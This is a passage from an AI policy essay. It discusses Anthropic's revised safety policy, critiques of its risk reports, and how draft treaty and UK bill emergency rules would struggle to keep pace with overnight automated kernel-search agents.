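Anthropic's own threshold triggers added safeguards and reporting rather than a halt. The company once promised to halt training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, but it dropped that pledge in February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic has met the threshold and plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, improve its security and publish reviewed risk reports. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the ones with the weakest protections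 would set the pace. If an agent at Anthropic found a kernel that gave an 8 percent speedup, the company would have a record of the work and could use the kernel the same day.

Anthropic has also written in a blog post that the world would benefit from the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* calls the post's language deliberately vague and takes it as a sign that companies won't lead a slowdown. GovAI's assessment of the company's policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but notes that the risk reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose. That is a serious weakness for a rule about automated research, because the company would be judging how much automation had sped up its own work.

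### When a search outruns the rule

Treaties usually take years to amend, so the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* lets the director-general of its agency immediately change which research is restricted. The change lasts thirty days. To extend it, the Executive Council has 24 hours to look for consensus and then votes.

Thirty days is fast for diplomacy, but an AutoKernel agent completes 300 to 400 experiments a night, so in that time it could run 9,000 to 12,000 on a single GPU. In the 8 percent case, the agent starts in the evening and finishes by morning, and the director-general learns of the kernel only when somebody reports it. An emergency order issued after the discovery can still keep the kernel out of declared runs and slow its publication. But if the order names one technique too narrowly, the next night's search may find a similar one that it doesn't cover.

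Sudden changes are also hard on the people who have to obey them. If the rule changes overnight, a search that was legal when an engineer left work could produce a restricted result by morning. Critics of research bans reasonably object to letting an official change a criminal prohibition that quickly, while supporters reasonably fear that a dangerous method would spread during a month of debate. A fair rule would require operators to stop once they receive notice of the change. Model suppliers could pass the notice on by changing their filters within hours, but a government would have to notify operators who have their own chips and models.

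The British bill wouldn't be faster here. Its emergency directions can last six months and apply to people who haven't broken any rule, but the trigger is an AI system's growing skill at things like hacking or manipulation, which a faster kernel doesn't involve. The minister would instead have to issue a suspension notice, which requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to.

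This problem affects approved lists least. A new kernel starts out unapproved, so a slow official delays its use in monitored runs instead of letting it through. This would no longer hold if silence eventually counted as consent, as it does for declared runs.
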